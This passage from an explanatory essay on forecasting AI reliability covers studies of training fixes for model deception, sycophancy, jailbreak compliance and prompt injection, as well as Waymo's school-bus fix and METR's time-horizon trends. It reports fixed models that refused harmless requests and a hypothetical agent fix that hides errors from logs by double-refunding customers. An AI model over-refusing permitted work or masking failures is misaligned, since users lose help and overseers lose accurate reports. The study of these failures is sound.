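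Restoring a fault may therefore show that it can cause failures, but not how much of an improvement came from removing it. In Yang and colleagues' version of the GPT-2 test, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210. Quietening the toxic neurons alone lowered it only to 0.465, so a forecaster who had credited them with the whole effect would have expected too large a drop. If the example agent's failures returned when the developers restored the date error, that would confirm that the error matters. The developers would still have to count the failures to know whether fixing it accounted for 15 points of the improvement or 5.

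### Fixes on unseen variants

The largest of these studies, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether fixes for AI misbehaviour work beyond the tests used to develop them. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for ten problems in small open-weight models. The problems included deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. For each problem, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks.

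For each problem, the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods nearly always helped in open-ended audits too, where another AI model invented situations to provoke the problem.

By design, the held-out benchmarks tested the same mechanism, lying under pressure, in new situations. Chen and colleagues treat lying on instruction as a different mechanism, and a fix for one may not help with the other. Their results therefore support a forecast that a model will lie less under new kinds of pressure, but not a forecast that it will lie less in general.

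Fixes developed against a single benchmark carried over much less to other tests. In one experiment, agents saw only their score on one test of prompt injection, in which a model reads text containing hidden instructions. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On two benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, it closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

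Higher benchmark scores also stopped helping after a point. For deception, a middle-ranked method scored 5.4 in the open-ended audit and the top-ranked method scored 5.7, on a ten-point scale where lower is better. The difference is within the margin of error, so the top method's extra benchmark gains seem to have added nothing. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two problems, and say they can't tell whether returns flatten or just grow slowly.

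### Using the short run only once

Suppose the example agent's developers looked through the update for a cause only after seeing the 28 successes. They noticed the date correction and became 77% sure that it had worked. If they multiply those odds by the Bayes factor of 7.7, they reach 96%, but they count the same thirty tasks twice. They would have said 30% before the run, so the 77% already reflects its results.

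The forecaster should estimate what probability they should have given the explanation before the run, then update that estimate once to account for the run. This is easier if someone wrote the explanation down in advance. Chen and colleagues required their agents to describe each method, and why it should work, before training the model. Their system froze the description before any results came in, and an AI monitor checked that it matched the code.

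A good score can still prompt a useful search for causes. If the developers check the old logs after the run and find the date error in 150 of the 200 failures, they have new evidence, because those failures came from other tasks. An explanation based on patterns in the thirty new results needs testing on fresh tasks.

The total score also can't show which part of an update was responsible for an improvement. Suppose the update contained ten equally plausible changes, with a 30% chance that exactly one of them would raise the success rate to 95% and a 70% chance that none would. Each change then has a 3% chance of being the one that works. After the run, the probability that one of them worked is 77%, but the probability for each change is only 7.7%. To identify the one that worked, the developers need to know which kinds of failure disappeared, or to undo the changes one at a time.

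### Mechanisms in medicine and psychology

Philosophers of medicine have long argued about how much weight mechanisms deserve. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a cause normally takes both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the outcome and evidence that a mechanism connects them. Each makes up for a weakness in the other, since a difference in outcomes might be due to luck or to another difference between the patients, and a mechanism might have side effects that cancel its benefits.

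Critics of the Russo-Williamson thesis point to treatments that doctors were right to adopt before anyone understood them. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The share of mothers who died fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June, decades before germ theory explained why. Defenders reply that the thesis only requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. A forecaster doesn't have to settle this, because a forecast can use either kind of evidence alone and be less certain. A tested mechanism can add a lot to a forecast based on thirty results. If there are ten thousand, it adds little to the estimate of the current success rate, but it still helps predict where that rate will hold.

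The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of a fact that should override a statistical record. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg, so the formula's estimate no longer applies. An agent's 80% record is similarly out of date once developers have removed the cause of most of its failures. But Meehl also argued that experts see too many exceptions, and that simple formulas usually predict at least as well as experts do. A broken leg justifies an exception because it is easy to verify and has an obvious effect. A fault comes close to that standard if it reliably causes failures when developers restore it, but a plausible story about an update is not enough.

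A forecast based on a well-confirmed mechanism can still be wrong. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with frequent irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, more than double the rate among those taking a placebo (26 of 743).

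In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, some methods scored very well on tests of refusing harmful requests, but the models also refused harmless ones, and in the worst case complied with only 6% of them. The researchers found this because they tested harmless requests too. A buyer should similarly check outcomes in addition to the error that the developers targeted. For example, if a fix makes the agent repeat any refund request that returns an error, the errors may disappear from the log while some customers get two refunds.

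Explaining a claim can also make people more confident in it than the evidence justifies. In a 1991 review, Derek Koehler concluded that people who explain or imagine why a claim might be true come to believe it more strongly. He argued that they temporarily treat the claim as true, then keep interpreting the evidence as if it were. In a 1980 experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, participants read two cases suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. After learning that the cases were invented, participants who had written an explanation held on to the belief more strongly than those who hadn't. People could explain either result, so a convincing explanation was not evidence that the result was true.

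Explaining the opposite outcome tends to reduce the effect. Before crediting the date correction for the improvement, a forecaster could write the best explanation of how an unchanged agent could have scored 28 out of 30, such as an easy week with few order lookups, and then check the logs for evidence of it. This matters more as AI systems take over diagnosing other AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI-produced safety research could look compelling while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A language model can write a fluent explanation for any score, so fluency shouldn't raise the prior probability that an explanation is true.

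### Whether old evidence survives retraining

The forecast of 95% assumes that the update removed the date error without changing the rest of the agent's behaviour, including the other 5 percentage points of failure. Knowing that the date error is gone isn't enough to confirm this. In conventional software, engineers can often trace which parts of a program a change affects and keep their test results for the rest. A common argument is that this doesn't work for neural networks, because training can alter every parameter and nobody can work out the effects by inspection. If so, evidence about an earlier version would be hard to reuse.

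The toxicity research supports part of this argument. DPO barely changed any parameter in Lee and colleagues' model, yet it cut toxicity by more than half. Small parameter changes can produce large changes in behaviour, so engineers can't assume that a lightly retrained model is otherwise unchanged.

Fixes by retraining can also do damage that standard checks miss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's score on three tests of general ability, but a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. On the test of how well a model follows instructions, scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Each drop was within its margin of error, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why all ten scores fell. The researchers acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse but can't show that ability is unchanged.

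The old record is still useful, but developers have to measure how much of it carries over, by running both versions on the same tasks and checking how far past updates changed behaviour they weren't meant to affect. In the old record, failures unrelated to the date error occurred on 5% of tasks, with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the update only corrects a line of ordinary code that formats dates, that figure probably still applies, and the success rate after a working fix should be between about 94% and 96%. If the developers retrained the model instead, and past retraining changed the rate of unrelated failures by a standard deviation of 2 points, the central forecast is still 95% but the range widens to 91–99%.

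The type of fix also affects how long it lasts. A fix in ordinary code may well survive when developers replace the model. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their trained-in fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, so a forecaster shouldn't assume the next version of a model will keep them.

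## A real case: Waymo's school-bus software fix

In late 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo's engineers traced the problem to one software release and updated every affected car in under two weeks. More violations followed, and a year later the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was still asking whether the fix had been adequate.

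### The record

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Austin's school district can count violations unusually well because all 519 of its buses have had cameras since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor's staff screen the footage, and district police decide whether to cite the car's owner, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports. The videos of Waymo violations start in the first week of classes in August 2025.

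NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October, after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to students getting off.

On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin district in a letter that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November. By then, Austin ISD (2025) had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school pick-up and drop-off hours, and Waymo refused.

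Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, so some cars were still running the old software. A forecaster who counted violations from the date of the letter could have attributed the old software's errors to the update.

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. All of them already had the update, so the recall formally recorded the existing fix rather than introducing a new one. Meanwhile, the violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation by 1 December, and the district's count reached 24 by mid-January 2026. FOX 7 Austin dates the latest four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12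 January. (13 December was a Saturday, so that date may be wrong.) Other counts differ slightly, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 for late January.

### What the fix could remove

Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The 20 August release, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. The fix gives staying stopped priority over getting out of the way.

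This explanation is specific and believable. Waymo identified 12 citations as related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. But Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven had some other cause or one that Waymo hadn't identified. Atlanta's school district had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so the August release can't explain all of them.

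So even if the update removed this fault completely, a forecaster with the recall report should have expected Austin's violations to fall by at most 12/19, or 63%. This is the same calculation as for the example agent's date error.

### Violations per school day

None of the parties has published rates for before and after the fix, so these figures are rough estimates from the public counts. Austin ISD's letter gives an average of 1.5 violations a week, which implies about 13 weeks of school, or 60 school days after allowing for a few holidays. There were about 26 school days between 18 November and 13 January, assuming a week off at Thanksgiving and two weeks at Christmas.

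| Period | Violations | School days | Violations per school day |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to 17 November | 19 | 60 | 0.32 |
| 18 November to 13 January | 5 | 26 | 0.19 |

The violation rate fell by 39%. If nothing had changed, each of the 24 violations would have had a 26/86, or 30%, chance of occurring in the later period, and the binomial formula gives a 22% chance that five or fewer would have occurred then. The 95% interval for the new rate runs from 18% to 168% of the old one, so the change could be anything from a drop of about four-fifths to a rise of about two-thirds.

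The comparison also depends on when the violations happened. The district learned of three of the 19 violations only between 18 and 20 November. They probably happened earlier, since reviewing the footage takes time. But if all three happened after 17 November, the counts become 16 and 8, and the rate would have risen slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31 per school day.

Five violations rule out a near-perfect fix. At the old rate, we would expect about 8.2 violations in 26 school days, or 0.8 if the update had removed nine-tenths of them. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, five violations are about 60 times more probable if the update did nothing than if it removed nine-tenths.

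The count fits much better with a complete repair of the one fault Waymo described. That repair would remove 12/19 of the violations, leaving about three in 26 school days, and five or more would then occur 19% of the time. In that case, the cars kept passing buses for other reasons. But the count is only 1.2 times as probable under this hypothesis as under no change, so we can't tell from it which is true.

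School days are also a poor measure of exposure. It would be better to count how often Waymo cars met a stopped school bus, which could have changed a lot if the company put more cars in Austin or if fewer people took taxis over the holidays. Blad reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" nationwide. If that means 3,000, then 1.5 violations a week would be one failure in 2,000 encounters. But the true failure rate is probably higher, because that calculation divides violations in one city by encounters across the whole country.

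In a letter to Waymo on 3 December, NHTSA (2025) asked for the missing data: the number of stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered, the software version in use at each incident, and the times of the cars' requests for remote help. Those answers would allow a proper comparison, but they aren't public.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo said in December that the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). In January it told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. It published no rates with either statement.

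The comparison could well be true. Austin police told FOX 7 Austin that they had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds. Waymo's 24 are about one in 300 of those. If Waymo cars make up more than one in 300 of the vehicles that encounter Austin's school buses, they break this law less often than average. School Transportation News treats a similar total as a full year's violations, which would put the threshold nearer one in 150. Nobody has published Waymo's share of those encounters.

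The police also complained that Waymo kept getting violations, whereas about 98% of people who received one in the first semester didn't receive a second. This comparison is an unfair measure of how badly the cars drive, because Waymo owns a whole fleet and most people own one or two cars. But the complaint is reasonable as a point about correction, because a company that can change every car's behaviour with one update ought to be able to stop repeating a mistake.

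Being better than human drivers also doesn't show that the fix worked. If Waymo's cars were already better than the average human driver in October, they would still have been better after an update that did nothing.

### A second route to the same failure

The 12 January violation had a cause that the November update wasn't designed to remove. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

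At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

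The software had done what the fix required up to the moment it received the wrong answer. A forecast based only on the software fault would therefore have left out a whole category of failure. The expected number of violations is really a sum:

violations = encounters × (rate from the old fault + rate from wrong remote answers + rate from other causes)

and the update was aimed mainly at the first term. (It also included other, unspecified improvements to behaviour around school buses.) The second term is the share of encounters in which a car asks for help, multiplied by the share of those questions that a worker answers wrongly and the car then acts on. With 3,000 encounters a week, questions in 2% of them and wrong answers to 1% of the questions, there would be 0.6 violations a week. Those percentages are invented, but they show that a small human error rate could sustain a large part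 of Austin's old total of 1.5 a week.

The fix might have made this second route more common, because a car that waits longer at a bus may have more occasions to request help. We don't know whether it did.

The other four violations after the update have no published explanation. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes one on 19 December, when a car slowed but didn't stop completely while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. That looks more like the original fault than the remote worker's mistake, although a video taken from outside the car can't show why it kept moving. Reading the car's logs might show whether it was the original fault, just as reading the example agent's two remaining failures showed whether the old fault had caused them.

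Testing with real buses didn't end the violations straight away either. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. Waymo described the session as collecting data on different light patterns, so the company may not have changed the software before those violations.

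### Most incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA uses recall queries to check whether an earlier recall solved the problem. A query can lead to a new recall, but opening one is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's opening document, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The opening document lists eight Austin citations, but the total number of incidents is confidential.

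That majority does not prove that the fix failed, because the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it. By 6 November 2026, Austin had had about 170 school days since the update, compared with 60 between the start of the 2025 school year and the update. If the number of violations per school day had stayed the same, 74% of them would have come after the fix. If the fix had halved that rate, 59% would still have come after. For most violations to fall before the fix, the rate would have had to drop by more than 65%, or by more than 82% per car if twice as many cars were on the road afterwards.

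NHTSA's count probably covers different periods and more cities, so these percentages only illustrate the problem. NHTSA's December letter asked about incidents over the previous three years, and a longer period before the fix would make it look worse if most incidents came afterwards. But Waymo was smaller in those years, and people were less likely to report a car passing a bus before the investigation made news.

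Waymo told Reuters in reply that it had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). If that statement is complete, it is much better evidence than the five violations up to January. Austin had roughly 95 school days from the start of April to early November. The rate before the fix would produce about 30 violations in that time, and the rate just after it about 18. Zero violations would be almost impossible unless something had changed. With no violations in 95 days, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at 3/95, or about one violation every 32 school days, which is a tenth of the original rate.

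However, a violation leads to a citation only if a bus camera records the car, reviewers pass the footage on, and police issue the notice. Most US cities may not look for these violations as carefully as Austin does. Bot Mutiny couldn't verify Waymo's claim, and the best check would be the Austin district's own log since March.

Even if the claim of a clean run is true, the November 2025 update doesn't explain it well. Violations continued for at least two months after that update, so a later change probably contributed, such as new software, different instructions for remote workers or fewer cars near schools at busy times. A forecaster needs to know which, because an improvement that came from running fewer cars near schools could disappear when the company expands.

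The two statements can both be true. If there were no more incidents after March, the majority that NHTSA counted after the fix must have happened within about 75 school days. To outnumber the incidents from the 60 school days before the fix, they must have happened at a daily rate at least 80% of the old one. Otherwise, incidents continued after March without citations.

### Forecasts at three dates

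At the rate before the fix, Austin's bus cameras would record about 16 violations by Waymo cars in the next 50 school days.

On 20 November 2025, a forecaster knew that Waymo had announced a fix but had no useful results from it. Suppose they gave it a 20% chance of having done nothing, a 50% chance of having halved the rate and a 30% chance of having removed nine-tenths of the violations. The forecast is the weighted average, 7.6 violations. By mid-January, Bayes' rule would have changed those probabilities a lot:

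| Effect of the fix | Probability in November | Violations expected in 26 school days | Probability after five violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8.2 | 17% |
| Halved the rate | 50% | 4.1 | 82% |
| Removed nine-tenths | 30% | 0.8 | Less than 1% |

The January forecast for the next 50 school days rises to just over 9 because a near-perfect fix is no longer plausible, even though the rate has been lower since the update.

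Choosing sensible starting probabilities is easy when you know what happened next. A forecaster who trusted Waymo more might have started with 10%, 20% and 70%, and forecast 4.3 violations in November. But after the same five violations, that forecaster would also have raised the forecast to just over 9, because that result was so improbable under the hypothesis the two forecasters disagreed about most.

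In November 2025, the most useful new data would have been the December violations and the causes of each. The recall report of 10 December would also have helped, because it showed that the known fault accounted for at most 12 of the 19 violations. For the January forecast, the most useful new information was the NTSB's account, published on 3 March. That account wouldn't have lowered the expected total by itself, since a remote worker could make the same mistake again. It would have given the forecaster reason to expect little further progress until Waymo changed how its cars and remote workers handle school buses, and to lower the forecast if Waymo made those changes.

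By 10 November 2026, the forecast depends mostly on whether the clean run reflects a real fall in violations. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it does. In that case, if we considered all violation rates equally likely before the 95 clean school days, we should now expect 0.5 violations in the next 50. Suppose the remaining 20% is the chance that citations have stopped tracking violations, which continue at the January rate of about 9 per 50 school days. The weighted average of the two cases is 2.3 violations, but the most likely number is zero, with a probability of about 52%.

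Two or more new violations on camera in those 50 school days would raise the 20% doubt to nearly 70%, while no new violations would almost eliminate it. The forecast could change sooner if NHTSA published incidents by month and cause, along with the number of bus encounters.

The forecast also assumes that Waymo doesn't greatly expand its Austin fleet. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to an October report that the company plans to quintuple its total fleet to 20,000 vehicles. If the Austin fleet grew in proportion, the failure rate per encounter would have to fall by four-fifths to keep the number of violations the same.

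## When recent AI progress looks faster than the long trend

Waymo's engineers were repairing a system already on the road. Forecasters also have to predict how well future models will work, usually by extending the trend across past models. Recent models have improved much faster than the long record would suggest, so forecasters face a similar problem in deciding how much of the new pace to project forward.

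### How METR fits a time horizon

Many forecasters use METR's chart of the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures it. With the trend line added, the steps are:

1. Pay professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. If there are no reliable times, use an estimate.
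2. Run the model six times on each task.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's success probability p from the human time t: log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).
4. Find the task length at which p is 50%, which is 2 to the power α/β.
5. Plot the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time.

A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means the success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

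### Three doubling times from one chart

In January, METR (2026) published estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time depends on which models the fitted line includes. The last column starts from 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 12-hour horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
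| All since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 43 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 209 hours |

A forecaster who wants to combine the longest and shortest windows should average their doublings per year, because growth compounds. The rates are 1.86 and 4.12 doublings a year, so the average is 2.99, which gives a forecast of 95 hours. Averaging the doubling times would give 143 days and a forecast of only 71 hours, while averaging the two final horizons would give 126 hours. A forecaster who gives the recent window twice as much weight as the long one would forecast 124 hours.

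Some of the faster pace came from changing the test. For models released since 2023, METR's previous task set gave a doubling time of 165 days, while the new one gives 131. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Errors in the human completion times matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the recorded times. These adjustments changed the doubling time by no more than 10%, although a systematic error in the times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the slope unchanged. But the slope could be wrong if METR recruited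 stronger professionals for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

For a one-year forecast, current performance is even less certain than the rate of improvement. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range. The one-year forecasts from the slowest and fastest trends differ by a factor of less than five. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the set provided little evidence of its upper limit. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

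### What METR's November update adds

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (110 days) and reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

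If a work week is 40 hours, the result can test the three January trends, since METR calculated them before OpenAI released Astra. Here is what each trend would have predicted for Astra's release in September, starting from either of two earlier models:

| Starting point | 196-day trend | 131-day trend | 89-day trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, about 5 hours | 14 hours | 22 hours | 46 hours |
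| Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours | 25 hours | 37 hours | 62 hours |

The long trend gives too low a forecast from either starting point. The 89-day trend comes closest when it starts from Opus 4.5, but the 131-day trend comes closest when it starts from Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later.

The interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about one doubling. If these comparisons have an error of that size, Astra's result favours the 89-day trend over the 196-day one by a Bayes factor of 3.3 when the forecast starts from Opus 4.5. When it starts from Opus 4.6, the factor is 1.0, which is no evidence either way. The two trends move apart by 2.3 doublings a year, so one such comparison would typically take about 13 months to reach a Bayes factor of 20. The change of task set makes these factors uncertain.

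### Epoch's test for a faster trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a single straight trend still predicts new models best. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- METR's time horizons, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of maths benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks.

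For each one, the researchers compared eight curves: a straight line, a line that could break once, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upward. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.) They fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its errors on models released over the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process. They also removed data points to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

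The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't establish a precise growth rate.

The jump can make a fitted trend too steep. Suppose horizons double twice a year throughout a two-year window, and a new method adds one extra doubling in the middle. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models would have a slope of 2.75 doublings a year, or one every 133 days, even though the pace before and after the jump was one every 183 days. A forecaster who extended the line would be treating the one-off gain as if it recurred.

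On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a real acceleration.

The proposed cause is plausible, but its effect has not been isolated. Over the same few months, developers started using more computing power for each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and maths, and those subjects dominate the three measures that accelerated. A forecaster predicting how well models will handle customer complaints therefore has less reason to expect the same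 speed-up.

### Different curves through the same data

Epoch found that the pace had increased since 2023. It is much harder to tell whether the pace is still increasing. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online, fitted four curves to METR's results: steady exponential growth, two that can accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ a lot. The mean forecast for a month-long 50% horizon is September 2028 with steady growth and November 2027 with a quadratic curve, while the curve that levels off almost never reaches that horizon.

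The choice between those dates comes from the prior. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development will favour the accelerating curves, and someone who expects shortages of computing power will favour the one that levels off. But the data didn't support slower-than-exponential growth, which the reanalysis's most flexible curve allowed. Under steady growth, the estimated doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, which excludes the seven-month trend. That interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

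The same proportional growth in the time horizon may also represent different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

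The flat stretch probably isn't the reason for the faster trend, although it might seem to be, since the horizons that Lee lists rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the systems' ability directly, without converting it to human time, the results closely matched a simplified version of METR's chart. The flat stretch is still a reason to be cautious about extrapolating, because nobody knows whether tasks that take weeks will get harder for AI at the same rate as tasks that take hours.

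### From half the time to nearly every time

A model that fails half the time is of little use to someone who can't check its work. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a chart based on 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance. METR replies that it also calculates time horizons at 80% success, and that the trends at the two levels are very similar, so it expects higher success levels to follow a similar trend.

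If the trends are parallel, the gap between them determines how long high reliability takes to arrive. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of the gap. Suppose every minute of a task carries the same risk h of a fatal mistake. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

p = e^(−ht)

Success falls to 50% at t = ln(2)/h and to 80% at t = ln(1.25)/h, so

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(1.25) / ln(2) = 0.32

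The 99% horizon would be one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. The published pairs don't fit this model well:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 42 minutes | 0.13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours | 4 hours | 0.25 |

These ratios are rough. The 42-minute figure comes from a METR researcher's comment on the reanalysis, and the researcher thought it referred to Opus 4.5. The 16-hour figure is the longest horizon METR's old task set could reliably measure. Still, all three ratios are below 0.32.

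One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If the risk of failure cut success to 50% after ten hours on half of all tasks, and after one hour on the other half, the ratio would be 0.24. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same AI repeatedly attempted the same task, all its attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

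At higher success rates, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed curve. If risk were constant, Opus 4.5 would have a 99% horizon of 4.6 minutes. The type of curve METR uses, fitted through Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, would put it at 23 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

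Even the 80% horizons are in dispute. METR estimated one at 42 minutes, but the reanalysis puts it at about 5 minutes when the horizon is defined for a randomly chosen task of a given length. A statistician who does some work with METR used the same definition and got horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspects that the reanalysis treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

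### Whether the gains reach real work

Results from inside AI companies are a better guide to the field than METR's tasks, though companies choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's did on the shorter ones, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Even the 196-day trend would predict about that much growth, so the figures don't show which trend is right.

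Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at 80% success in the same kind of data and finds far less progress. He estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. These tasks are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% task length grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

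Part of that difference in level was predictable, because an expert who knows a project may need only a tenth of the time METR's contractors take. The slower growth is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that agents can make rapid gains on tasks they usually fail without becoming dependable on easier ones. However, Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures to account for impossible requests and faulty tools, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

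Princeton's reliability tracker supports the same concern. The newer models tested were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on one benchmark.

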